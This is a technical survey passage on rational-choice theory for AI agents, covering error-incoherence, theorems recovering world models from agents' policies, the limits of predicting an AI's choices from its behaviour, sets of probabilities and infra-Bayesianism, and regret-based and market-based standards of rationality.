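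The paper takes its name from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" theory, which holds that behaviour becomes harder to describe by a single goal as intelligence increases. In the paper's synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew. This result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still fail unpredictably when it acts to bring one about.

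Error-incoherence also differs from breaking Savage's postulates. An agent with cyclic preferences breaks them, but has no variance if it makes the same mistake every time. A perturbed utility maximiser may act differently on every attempt even though its beliefs and utilities never change. To learn whether an agent on a long task has a stable goal, researchers would need to look at what its attempts have in common as well as how much they vary.

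Some features of long tasks may make agents more consistent. Earlier decisions usually stay in the model's context, and forecasts were much more coherent within one chat than across separate ones. The user's instructions also supply a goal, so the preferences measured in these experiments matter mainly where the instructions leave a choice open. But this consistency may last only as long as the context does. If an agent resumes the task from a brief summary, its next choices may depend on what the summary mentions.

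Researchers could test whether an agent's beliefs are separate from its goals by changing one fact halfway through a task, such as the probability that a supplier will deliver on time. Repeating the task with a different goal but the same change would show whether the agent uses the new belief for both goals or has only learned a response that suits one.

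## Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model, meaning information from which one can predict what its actions would bring about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply keep observing and reacting. Experiments on particular systems can't settle the question, because the next system may behave differently, but a theorem could cover all capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at many goals with several steps, anyone who can query its policy can calculate an accurate world model from it. Observing and reacting therefore doesn't let such an agent avoid having a model.

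Their proof doesn't require the agent to satisfy Savage's postulates or any other axiom of rationality. It requires only competence, which observers can measure.

### The goals and the standard of success

The environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this theorem, a world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities.

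A goal consists of conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Conditions can form a chain that must be met in order, and a goal can combine several chains with "or". For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest chain. The agent receives the goal and the history so far as input and responds with an action.

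The agent meets the standard if, for every goal up to depth N, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a regret bound. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### Finding the switching point

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 30% of the time and then swings shut again. An observer who doesn't know this number can give the robot goals and watch its first action. The observer offers a choice between two compound goals:

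- wave first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- beep first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. After that it can only keep pushing, so its chance of success follows from the binomial distribution.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
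| 1 | 15% | 85% | beep |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | beep |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | wave |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | wave |

An optimal robot switches from beeping to waving at k = 3, the median number of openings, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. The switch would also come at 3 for any other probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so ten pushes can't narrow the estimate further. Savage measured an agent's probability of rain by comparing it with sequences of coin tosses. Here, the observer uses repeated pushes instead, and the robot never has to rank an act that nobody could perform.

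A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.5, the robot may already wave at k = 2, since 38% is more than half of 62%. It may also still beep at k = 3, since 35% is more than half of 65%. At k = 1 and k = 4, the worse option's probability is less than half the better one's. The robot must therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 pushes and the same δ, it must switch between 28 and 32.

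### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with n pushes has depth 2n + 1, because each push adds two conditions and the first action adds one. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.20 for ten pushes and 0.065 for a hundred, which is looser than the exact limits in the example. When δ is small and N is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√N plus a term of order 1/N. With long goals, the bound can be small even for a bad agent. If the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a thousand pushes, the error is at most 0.046.

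If an agent's goals are only ever to bring about some condition at the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot that knows that pushing opens the door more often than kicking will push, whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for such goals cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

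Rare events can also be missing from the model, which matters if one of them is a disaster. With ten pushes, an optimal robot chooses "at most 0 openings" whenever the door's chance of opening is below about 6.7%, so it chooses the same way whether the chance is 5% or 0.1%.

The recovered probabilities need not be coherent either. Suppose a push has three possible results, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With ten pushes and δ = 0.5, the robot's switching points can yield estimates of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3. With 100 pushes, the estimates add up to at most 1.06. They become nearly coherent because they approach the true probabilities, which are coherent. This convergence gives no reason to expect coherent forecasts about events that play no part in the agent's goals.

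### A test with simulated agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps before receiving goals. The test used a simpler procedure, which compares a run of one result with a run of the other. For the door, the observer would offer a choice between ten failures in a row, which have a 2.8% chance, and k openings in a row. Two openings have a 9% chance and three have 2.7%, so an optimal robot chooses the openings at k = 2 and switches to the failures at k = 3. The observer then solves P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰, using 2.5 as the midpoint between 2 and 3, and estimates the door's chance of opening, P, as 0.276.

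The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of exploration | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely helped with agents that had explored for only 500 steps, presumably because those agents' estimates were poor. More importantly, every agent failed completely at some goals. This violates the regret bound for any δ below 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. That makes the procedure more promising for real systems, which also tend to fail at some tasks.

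However, these agents built an explicit world model from their exploration and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a model when the agent has one. It doesn't show that an agent trained without a model acquires one, and support for that conclusion has to come from the theorem.

### Agents that choose at random

The theorem assumes that the agent always responds to the same history and goal with the same action, which language models usually don't do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. The observer now looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to wave than to beep.

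The limit is 1/2 because a robot can achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to wave or beep, it succeeds half the time, whatever k is, and the best possible rate is at most 1. It doesn't need to know how to find the door either, because these goals have no deadline and a robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times.

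Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten" joins 176 chains, one for each sequence of openings and failures that satisfies it. Each goal in the new proof joins only two.

### How close this comes to Savage's beliefs

Savage's theorem can assign probabilities to an agent that knows nothing about its environment. Richens and colleagues mention a policy that picks every action at random. Such a policy requires no knowledge, but an observer may still be able to find a probability and a utility function that fit it. Their own theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities to within the error bound, so it applies only to agents that have learned something.

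The same procedure can also recover beliefs that are wrong. Suppose the agent does nearly as well as possible as judged by its own world model instead of by the facts. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens 60% of the time would then switch at k = 6, and the observer would recover 0.6. This is closer to what Savage meant by a belief, but it assumes that the agent has a world model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

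The starting state and the transition probabilities give the P factors in the formula for a strategy's expected utility. But small errors in the estimated probabilities compound over long histories. If the true chance of success at each step is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.85, the estimated chance of ten successes in a row is 20% instead of 35%.

The recovered model also covers much less than "all future events", because it describes only the transitions that the goals test, in an environment with a fixed list of states. The robot's choices about doors don't reveal what it expects from an election. The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where anything irreversible happens, such as a vase breaking.

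The theorem doesn't identify a utility function either, because the observer supplies the goals and the robot tries for few openings or many as requested. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and a goal. As Levine points out, we can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

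The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses a world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say it proves only that the policy encodes one. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would also encode a world model in this sense. The number of goals grows so fast with their depth that such a table would be impractical, so a trained network would plausibly store the information more compactly. But that argument is about training and memory and isn't part of the proof.

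### Agents that cope with changes

In the theorem just described, the goal changes while the environment stays the same. An earlier result, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers changes to the environment under a fixed goal. Levine illustrates the idea with a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any such change would have to know what each device does.

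In another of Levine's examples, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose treatment A helps only patients with a certain gene, and treatment B helps only patients without it, curing 60% of them. The researchers control the share α of patients who have the gene, tell the agent what it is, and watch which treatment the agent chooses. If x is A's cure rate among patients with the gene, the treatments are equally good when

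α · x = (1 − α) · 0.6.

An agent that switches from B to A at α = 0.4 is acting as if x = 0.9. An observer who didn't know B's cure rate could infer from the switching point only that A's is 1.5 times as high.

The same method shows how common the gene is in the ordinary population, as implied by the agent's choices. The researchers draw patients from that population but give the gene to a randomly chosen share m of them. If β is the natural frequency, the share with the gene becomes m + (1 − m) · β. The agent should switch to A when this reaches 0.4. If it switches at m = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75β = 0.4, so β = 0.2 and the agent is acting as if 20% of people have the gene.

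Richens and Everitt repeat this with many changes to the environment, including ones that hide information from the agent. They assume that the observer knows the utility function and that the agent's single decision doesn't affect the factors that determine its utility. If the agent responds optimally to every such change, the observer can infer from its choices the joint probability of all the factors that influence its utility, and which factors cause which. If the agent has a small regret δ, the errors in the inferred model grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

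The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because a few finely balanced ones contain causes that can't be inferred from an agent's choices. For example, a factor may change how much the utility varies without changing its average. An agent that maximises expected utility can ignore this, so its choices give no evidence about the factor.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in a stable one. Suppose the state includes a barometer reading and the weather, which change together. From the transition probabilities, the agent can learn how often a low reading comes with a storm, and this can be enough to achieve any goal as long as nobody interferes. But it can't learn from them whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. To keep succeeding after someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that moving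 the needle doesn't affect the weather.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Both theorems assume success over a wide range of goals or changes, but people who deploy an AI system usually know only how it behaves in the environment where they trained or tested it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines what they can infer from that behaviour. It generously assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, that the observer knows its utility function, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are exactly right in the original environment.

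In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and utility is 1 if the patient does well. Blood pressure has two levels. The AI knows the following success rates.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (40% of patients) | 50% | 100% |
| Level 0 (60% of patients) | 33% | 33% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them?

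The AI has never seen how the remaining 60% of patients respond when the drug changes their blood pressure level. If they responded like patients already at level 1, treatment 1 would be better for them. But people whose blood pressure is naturally at that level may differ from everyone else in other ways. The paper constructs two world models that match every number in the table but make different predictions for these patients.

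| Success rate among all patients on the drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. Both models lead to the same earlier decisions, so no record of those decisions can show which model it has.

The observer can still calculate limits on each treatment's success rate. The 40% of patients naturally at level 1 contribute 0.4 · 50% = 20 percentage points to the success rate of treatment 0 and 40 points to that of treatment 1. The other patients can add anything from 0 to 60 points to either. The success rate is therefore between 20% and 80% for treatment 0, and between 40% and 100% for treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 from the start, with the same success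 rates at that level, the ranges would be 45% to 55% and 90% to 100%, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. In general, an AI's choices after a change are easier to predict if the change produces conditions the AI has often met before.

Evidence from several environments narrows the ranges further. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, not what changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

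This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem. If the hospital knew that the AI chose well for patients on the drug, those choices would help to reveal its world model, but the hospital doesn't know whether it does. We can use the theorems to infer what an agent must have learned if it succeeds in certain conditions, but we first have to establish that it succeeds.

Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have worked out equally well for the same person had they belonged to a different group. If utility runs from 0 to 1, then whatever the AI does, its belief about the difference in utility between the two cases could lie anywhere in an interval of width 1 that includes zero. So an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI considers its decisions unfair by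 this definition, or that it considers them even roughly fair.

The limits become even looser if the AI has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. Suppose that when a patient does well by the official measure, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Under the original assumptions, treatment 1 could be at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 by the AI's estimate. With the substitute goal, the guaranteed limit rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the difference could be as large as 100 points, the maximum possible.

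## What theories of rational choice do without a single joint probability?

An agent's choices may reveal precise probabilities about the doors it pushes but none about elections. Savage's postulates don't allow for such an agent, because they give every event exactly one probability. Other theories allow for it in different ways. Some let the agent have a set of probabilities, and some require only its next forecast. Others set standards for agents that can't finish their calculations, and still others treat the agent as several parties with separate beliefs and goals.

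### Sets of probabilities

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices between bets with a $100 prize on the colour of one ball drawn from such an urn.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
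| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No single probability fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires "black or yellow" to be more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black to be more likely than red. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with the same prize added for yellow.

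In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that permits these choices. The agent has a set of probabilities and values an act by its worst expected utility:

V(A) = min EU(A), taken over all probabilities in the set.

For the urn, the set contains every probability distribution that gives red 1/3, black b and yellow 2/3 − b, where b is between 0 and 2/3. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the last column of the table gives the value of each bet, and the agent picks A and D.

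Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. They kept the complete and transitive ranking but required independence only when both options are mixed with one that pays the same in every state. The rule violates the full independence axiom. A bet on black alone has a worst case of 0, and so does a bet on yellow alone. If a fair coin decides between these two bets, the chance of winning is b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2 = 1/3, whatever b is. The agent therefore prefers tossing the coin to either bet, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

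In return, the rule guarantees that if the true probability lies in the set, the expected utility of the chosen act is at least the value the rule assigns to it. But the rule doesn't help the agent choose if the set includes a catastrophe in which every act yields 0, the lowest possible utility, because all acts then tie at 0. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, therefore distinguish possibilities that the agent can weight from those it can't. If the agent gives the catastrophe a weight of 10%, every act's value falls to 90% of what it was, and the ranking stays the same.

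### Keeping to a plan after an observation

The worst-case rule causes trouble when the agent learns something before it chooses. Suppose the agent will be told whether the ball is yellow and must then pick C or D. Before it is told, it plans to pick D, because D's worst-case value is 2/3 and C's is 1/3.

If the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the obvious update is to condition each probability in the set on that fact. The chance of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. C can now win only on red and D only on black, so their worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 and 0, and the agent abandons its plan and picks C.

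This makes the agent exploitable. If it holds a C ticket, it will pay a small fee to swap it for D before the announcement, and another fee to swap back if the ball isn't yellow. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and the first fee was wasted. An agent that foresees its change of mind can avoid these trades, but it would then pay not to hear the announcement. Savage's agent never pays to avoid free information that doesn't affect the outcomes.

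*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning with sets of probabilities, prevents the reversal by changing the update. For each probability in the set, the agent keeps an offset, which records the utility it would have expected from the possibilities now ruled out. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, an agent that has observed L values an act f at

min [ E(f, counting only cases in L) + E(g, counting only cases outside L) ],

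where g is the payoff it would have received outside L. In the urn problem, both tickets win on yellow, so the offset is 2/3 − b. After the announcement that the ball isn't yellow, D is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3. C is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent keeps to D. The full rule also rescales the results, but here that changes nothing. If the set contains a single probability, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

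The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. If neither ticket paid on yellow, the offset would be zero, and the same announcement would lead the agent to bet on red.

### Learning from partial hypotheses

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) presented infra-Bayesianism as a way to learn without the grain of truth that AIXI needs. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of the environment unspecified. In an example from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation. It predicts only that the action's reward, plus a number measuring how good the next situation is, will average at least a certain amount. It predicts nothing about the other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world with many other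 agents, even if the learner can't model any of them.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study how efficiently an agent can learn such hypotheses. In each round the learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any probability over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option. Let V* be the expected reward of the option with the best worst case under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

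R_T = T · V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where rₜ is the reward in round t.

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines and considers two hypotheses, one that the first machine pays at least 40 cents a round on average and the other that the second pays at least 60 cents. The learner can play the second machine until its payouts fall clearly below what the 60-cent hypothesis allows, then switch to the first. It doesn't need to know how the machines determine their payouts. But the standard is lenient. If the 40-cent hypothesis is true and the second machine pays 55 cents, a learner that averages only 40 cents has no regret by this measure.

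Kosoy and Pathak's main theorem covers problems in which the reward and the hypotheses' constraints are linear. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm.

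Aryal and colleagues have built an infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. It had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learners in an environment with unknown odds. This result is not very surprising, because only the infra-Bayesian agent chose by its worst case, but it does check that the method works.

In Newcomb's problem, a player may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to leave the transparent one. The infra-Bayesian agent also succeeded at this problem, taking only the opaque box.

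### When AIXI's hypotheses fall silent

Sets of probabilities also arise in AIXI, whose probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1 because some of its hypotheses stop making predictions. For example, it might assign probability 0.5 to a percept with utility 10 and 0.3 to one with utility 2, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

We can treat the missing 0.2 of probability as the chance that the agent dies. If death has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5 · 10 + 0.3 · 2 = 5.6. If we instead rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, the expected utility is 5.6/0.8 = 7.

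Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing part as ignorance. They use the *Choquet integral*, which for a utility function without negative values is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all levels b from 0 upwards.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the incomplete hypothesis assigns to utility being at least b. Both percepts give a utility of at least 2, so this probability is 1 for b up to 2. Only the good percept gives more, so the probability is 0.5 for b between 2 and 10. The integral is 2 · 1 + 8 · 0.5 = 6. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest expected utility over every way of distributing the missing 0.2, gives the same answer. The lowest comes from assigning all of it to the bad percept, which gives 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2 = 6.

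Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and can be zero, the Choquet integral of the total reward equals AIXI's standard value function. When a hypothesis stops giving predictions, the worst that can follow is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. The standard AIXI agent can therefore be read as pessimistic about whatever its hypotheses don't predict. But they caution that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

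We have little reason to expect this pessimism from today's trained systems. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the average result, so a system learns to guard against the worst case only if developers include an adversary or penalise bad outcomes heavily. The small model Qwen3-4B preferred known odds to unknown ones, but it may have picked up that preference from human texts. A language model also states a single probability rather than a set. We could build a set from its answers to many versions of a question, but an irrelevant remark in one version, such as a mention of a phone battery, would then widen the set without making the event any more uncertain.

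### Forecasting one step at a time

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts it has issued and what then happened. Suppose a forecaster announces each evening, for a year, the chance of rain the next day. It hasn't said what it would have forecast if the weather had been different, or given a probability of rain on two consecutive days. If it followed a fixed rule that gave a forecast for every possible history, the chain rule would combine those forecasts into a joint probability, as it does for a language model's tokens. But Dawid's standard doesn't require such a rule, so the forecaster can consult new sources as they turn up.

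Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk turned this idea into a foundation for probability. In their game, Forecaster announces a probability pₙ. Skeptic then buys sₙ tickets at that price, each worth $1 if the event happens, and may sell tickets by choosing a negative number. If yₙ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, Skeptic's capital becomes

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ · (yₙ − pₙ).

The forecasts lose credibility if Skeptic multiplies its starting capital many times without ever risking debt. Suppose Forecaster always says 50%, but it rains on 24 of 30 days. If Skeptic spends 60% of its capital on rain tickets every day, its capital grows by 60% on each wet day and shrinks by 60% on each dry day. It ends the month with about $325 for every dollar it started with.

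Forecaster can protect itself without knowing anything about the weather if Skeptic's purchases change continuously with the price and Forecaster knows how. It looks for a price at which Skeptic would neither buy nor sell. If there isn't one, Skeptic must either buy at every price or sell at every price. In the first case Forecaster announces 1, in the second 0, and either way Skeptic can't gain. Vovk, Shafer and Akimichi Takemura call this *defensive forecasting*. It protects the forecasts against a particular test, or several tests combined into one, but doesn't make them informative about anything the tests leave out.

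### Regret against a set of strategies

The same approach works for actions. Instead of asking whether an agent maximises expected utility under its beliefs, we can compare its total reward with what a set S of rival strategies would have earned:

An agent's regret over rounds 1 to T is the total reward that the best single strategy σ in S would have earned, minus the total reward the agent earned, or max Σ rₜ(σ) − Σ rₜ.

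Here rₜ(σ) is what strategy σ would have earned in round t. In the umbrella problem, the strategies compared with the agent's might be "always carry", "never carry" and "carry only if it rained". If the best of them would have lost 80 over 100 days and the agent lost 95, the agent's regret is 15.

A well-known algorithm gives each rival a weight, lowers the weights of those that do badly, and each day follows a rival picked at random according to the weights. If rewards vary by at most c per round and there are N rivals, a suitable choice of weights keeps the expected regret below

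c · √(T · ln(N) / 2).

With three umbrella strategies and c = 4, the bound is about 30 after 100 days, or 0.30 per day, and about 297 after 10,000 days, or 0.03 per day. It holds for every sequence of weather, so the agent doesn't need a probability of rain.

The guarantee is relative to the rivals, so if all of them are bad, an agent without regret may be bad too. The algorithm also requires data on what each rival would have earned. Kosoy and Pathak point out that when the agent observes only the reward for its own choice, there is no hope of competing with a large set of rivals, and usually no guarantee is possible for an infinite set.

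A deeper problem is that an agent can have no regret and still do badly when its actions affect later rounds. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the opponent always copies the agent's previous move, an agent that always defects gets 1 per round after the first. Always cooperating against those same moves by the opponent would have scored 0, so the agent has no regret. But if it had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would have got 3 per round. With Savage's strategies, the agent avoids this mistake because it compares complete plans, including their effects on what it will later observe.

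Of the theories considered here, this one is closest to how developers train language models to predict text, because they score predictions one token at a time and don't check whether answers to different prompts fit together. However, the regret bound holds for an algorithm that keeps a weight for every rival, and it doesn't carry over to the usual training of a deep network.

### Prices for unproved statements

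Betting can also set a standard for agents that aren't logically omniscient. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction*, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. The reasoner updates its prices every day as a slow process of deduction settles more statements.

The traders are efficient programs whose purchases vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. Logical induction requires only that no such trader can exploit the market.

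Suppose the market keeps selling 5-cent tickets on ever more distant digits of pi, each of which pays $1 if its digit is 7. If sevens make up a tenth of these digits, a trader that buys every ticket gains an average of 5 cents per ticket, and its profit grows without limit. So the prices can't stay at 5 cents. If no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents, even though each digit is already a mathematical fact.

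Garrabrant's algorithm finds its prices much as Forecaster does, by looking for prices at which the traders' combined purchases can't make a significant profit. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability over all statements, but on any particular day they may be incoherent, and the theory doesn't establish how long it takes to correct a given mistake. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

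Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that using these prices to maximise expected utility fails because it is hard to say what untaken actions would have led to. An agent can randomise its choices so that it takes each action some of the time, but they don't think rationality should require that. Their theory instead sets a standard for choices directly.

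### Hypotheses that make promises

In each round, an agent in this theory faces a finite list of options. It picks one, estimates its reward as eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ. Both numbers are between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which could be all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ, but doesn't have to describe how the world works.

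A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions.

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average. The limit superior of (1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ) is at most 0.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent tests the hypothesis by taking its recommended option in some rounds. The sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall towards minus infinity, measured at the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

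Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a sure 0.6 and a binary digit of pi that it can't predict, which pays 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always correct. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so from some point on it must estimate its reward to be at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate its rewards, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. The unpredictable digits pay only 0.5 on average, so the agent must choose the sure option almost all the time.

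Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid for control, and none can bid more than the reward it promises or more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the action and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for instance 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round tends to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one that fails early can bid again later.

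With this allowance, hypothesis 1 receives about 9.8 in the first 10,000 rounds. If it predicts 0.9 but its recommendation always yields 0.5, it loses 0.4 each time it wins with a bid of 0.9, so it can win this way fewer than 25 times in those rounds.

The main theorems describe what these agents can do:

- The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. An agent can't cover every hypothesis that runs within its own time limit, except in trivial cases.
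- If some option is efficiently identifiable and guarantees an efficiently calculable reward of Lₜ in each round, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of Lₜ. Any scheme that takes money from it must therefore stop working in the long run.
- If an option's payoffs look random to every test within a suitable time limit and average μ, the agent eventually earns at least μ on average.
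- Two such agents that play the same game repeatedly can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone by a fixed move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, that last theorem allows almost complete cooperation, since mutual cooperation yields 3 and each player can secure only 1 by defecting. But it also allows many other patterns, so it doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

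The theory also handles an agent whose choice is predicted. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chooses without randomness faces a contradiction, because the other option would be better than whichever one it knew it would take. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the sure 1/2, since the second option pays 0 whenever the agent tries it.

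Regret recommends something worse. If the agent takes the sure option in a share x of the rounds, it earns x/2 per round. By the usual calculation, always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2, and always taking the other would have earned x. The regret per round is

max(1/2, x) − x/2,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. An agent that minimises regret therefore earns 1/4 per round, half of what it could have had. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by never assigning rewards to untaken options.

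The theory doesn't guarantee that any particular decision will be good. An agent may choose badly for the first million rounds and still satisfy both conditions. It also aims only for the highest reward in the current round, and it can learn that a hypothesis is bad only by doing what the hypothesis recommends, which is dangerous if the recommended action destroys the agent. The theory doesn't describe a deployed language model well, because the model's weights usually stay fixed and it doesn't keep testing alternatives. The theory's agent is more like a reinforcement learner in training, which estimates future rewards and corrects the estimates when they prove too high.

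Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, model limited computation differently. Their agent starts with a prior Q, which reflects what it already knows about good choices, and pays a cost for departing from it. For a choice between policies with known utilities, it picks policy x with probability proportional to

Q(x) · exp(α · U(x)),

where α measures how much the agent can deliberate. If a habit has prior probability 0.9 and utility 0, and a better policy has prior probability 0.1 and utility 1, the agent picks the better one 45% of the time at α = 2 and 94% at α = 5.

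This fits one common way of training language models, in which developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal policy under that penalty has the same form. However, the theory relaxes the requirement to maximise and can still use a joint probability over outcomes.

### Agents made of parts

The hypotheses in the auction compete for control of one agent. Other researchers give the parts of an agent their own goals. John Wentworth models an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with a utility function, that accepts a trade only if no member vetoes it. John and David, who shared a pizza in the discussion of money pumps, are such a committee. Their final topping depends on the one they start with, because they keep mushroom when offered anchovy and keep anchovy when offered mushroom.

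The parts can also disagree about facts. Suppose John thinks rain is 20% likely tomorrow and David thinks it is 80% likely, and they must settle today who will choose tomorrow's meal. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance. If they agree that David chooses when it rains and John when it doesn't, each thinks he has an 80% chance of choosing. Andrew Critch has shown that efficient agreements between parties with different beliefs generally shift influence in this way towards whoever predicted better.

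After this deal, the pair's ranking of meals changes with the weather, so no single probability combined with one fixed ranking describes them. Savage's postulate of stable tastes (P3) rules out such changes. We could still describe the pair with a utility function that depends on the state, but then their choices would no longer determine a unique probability.

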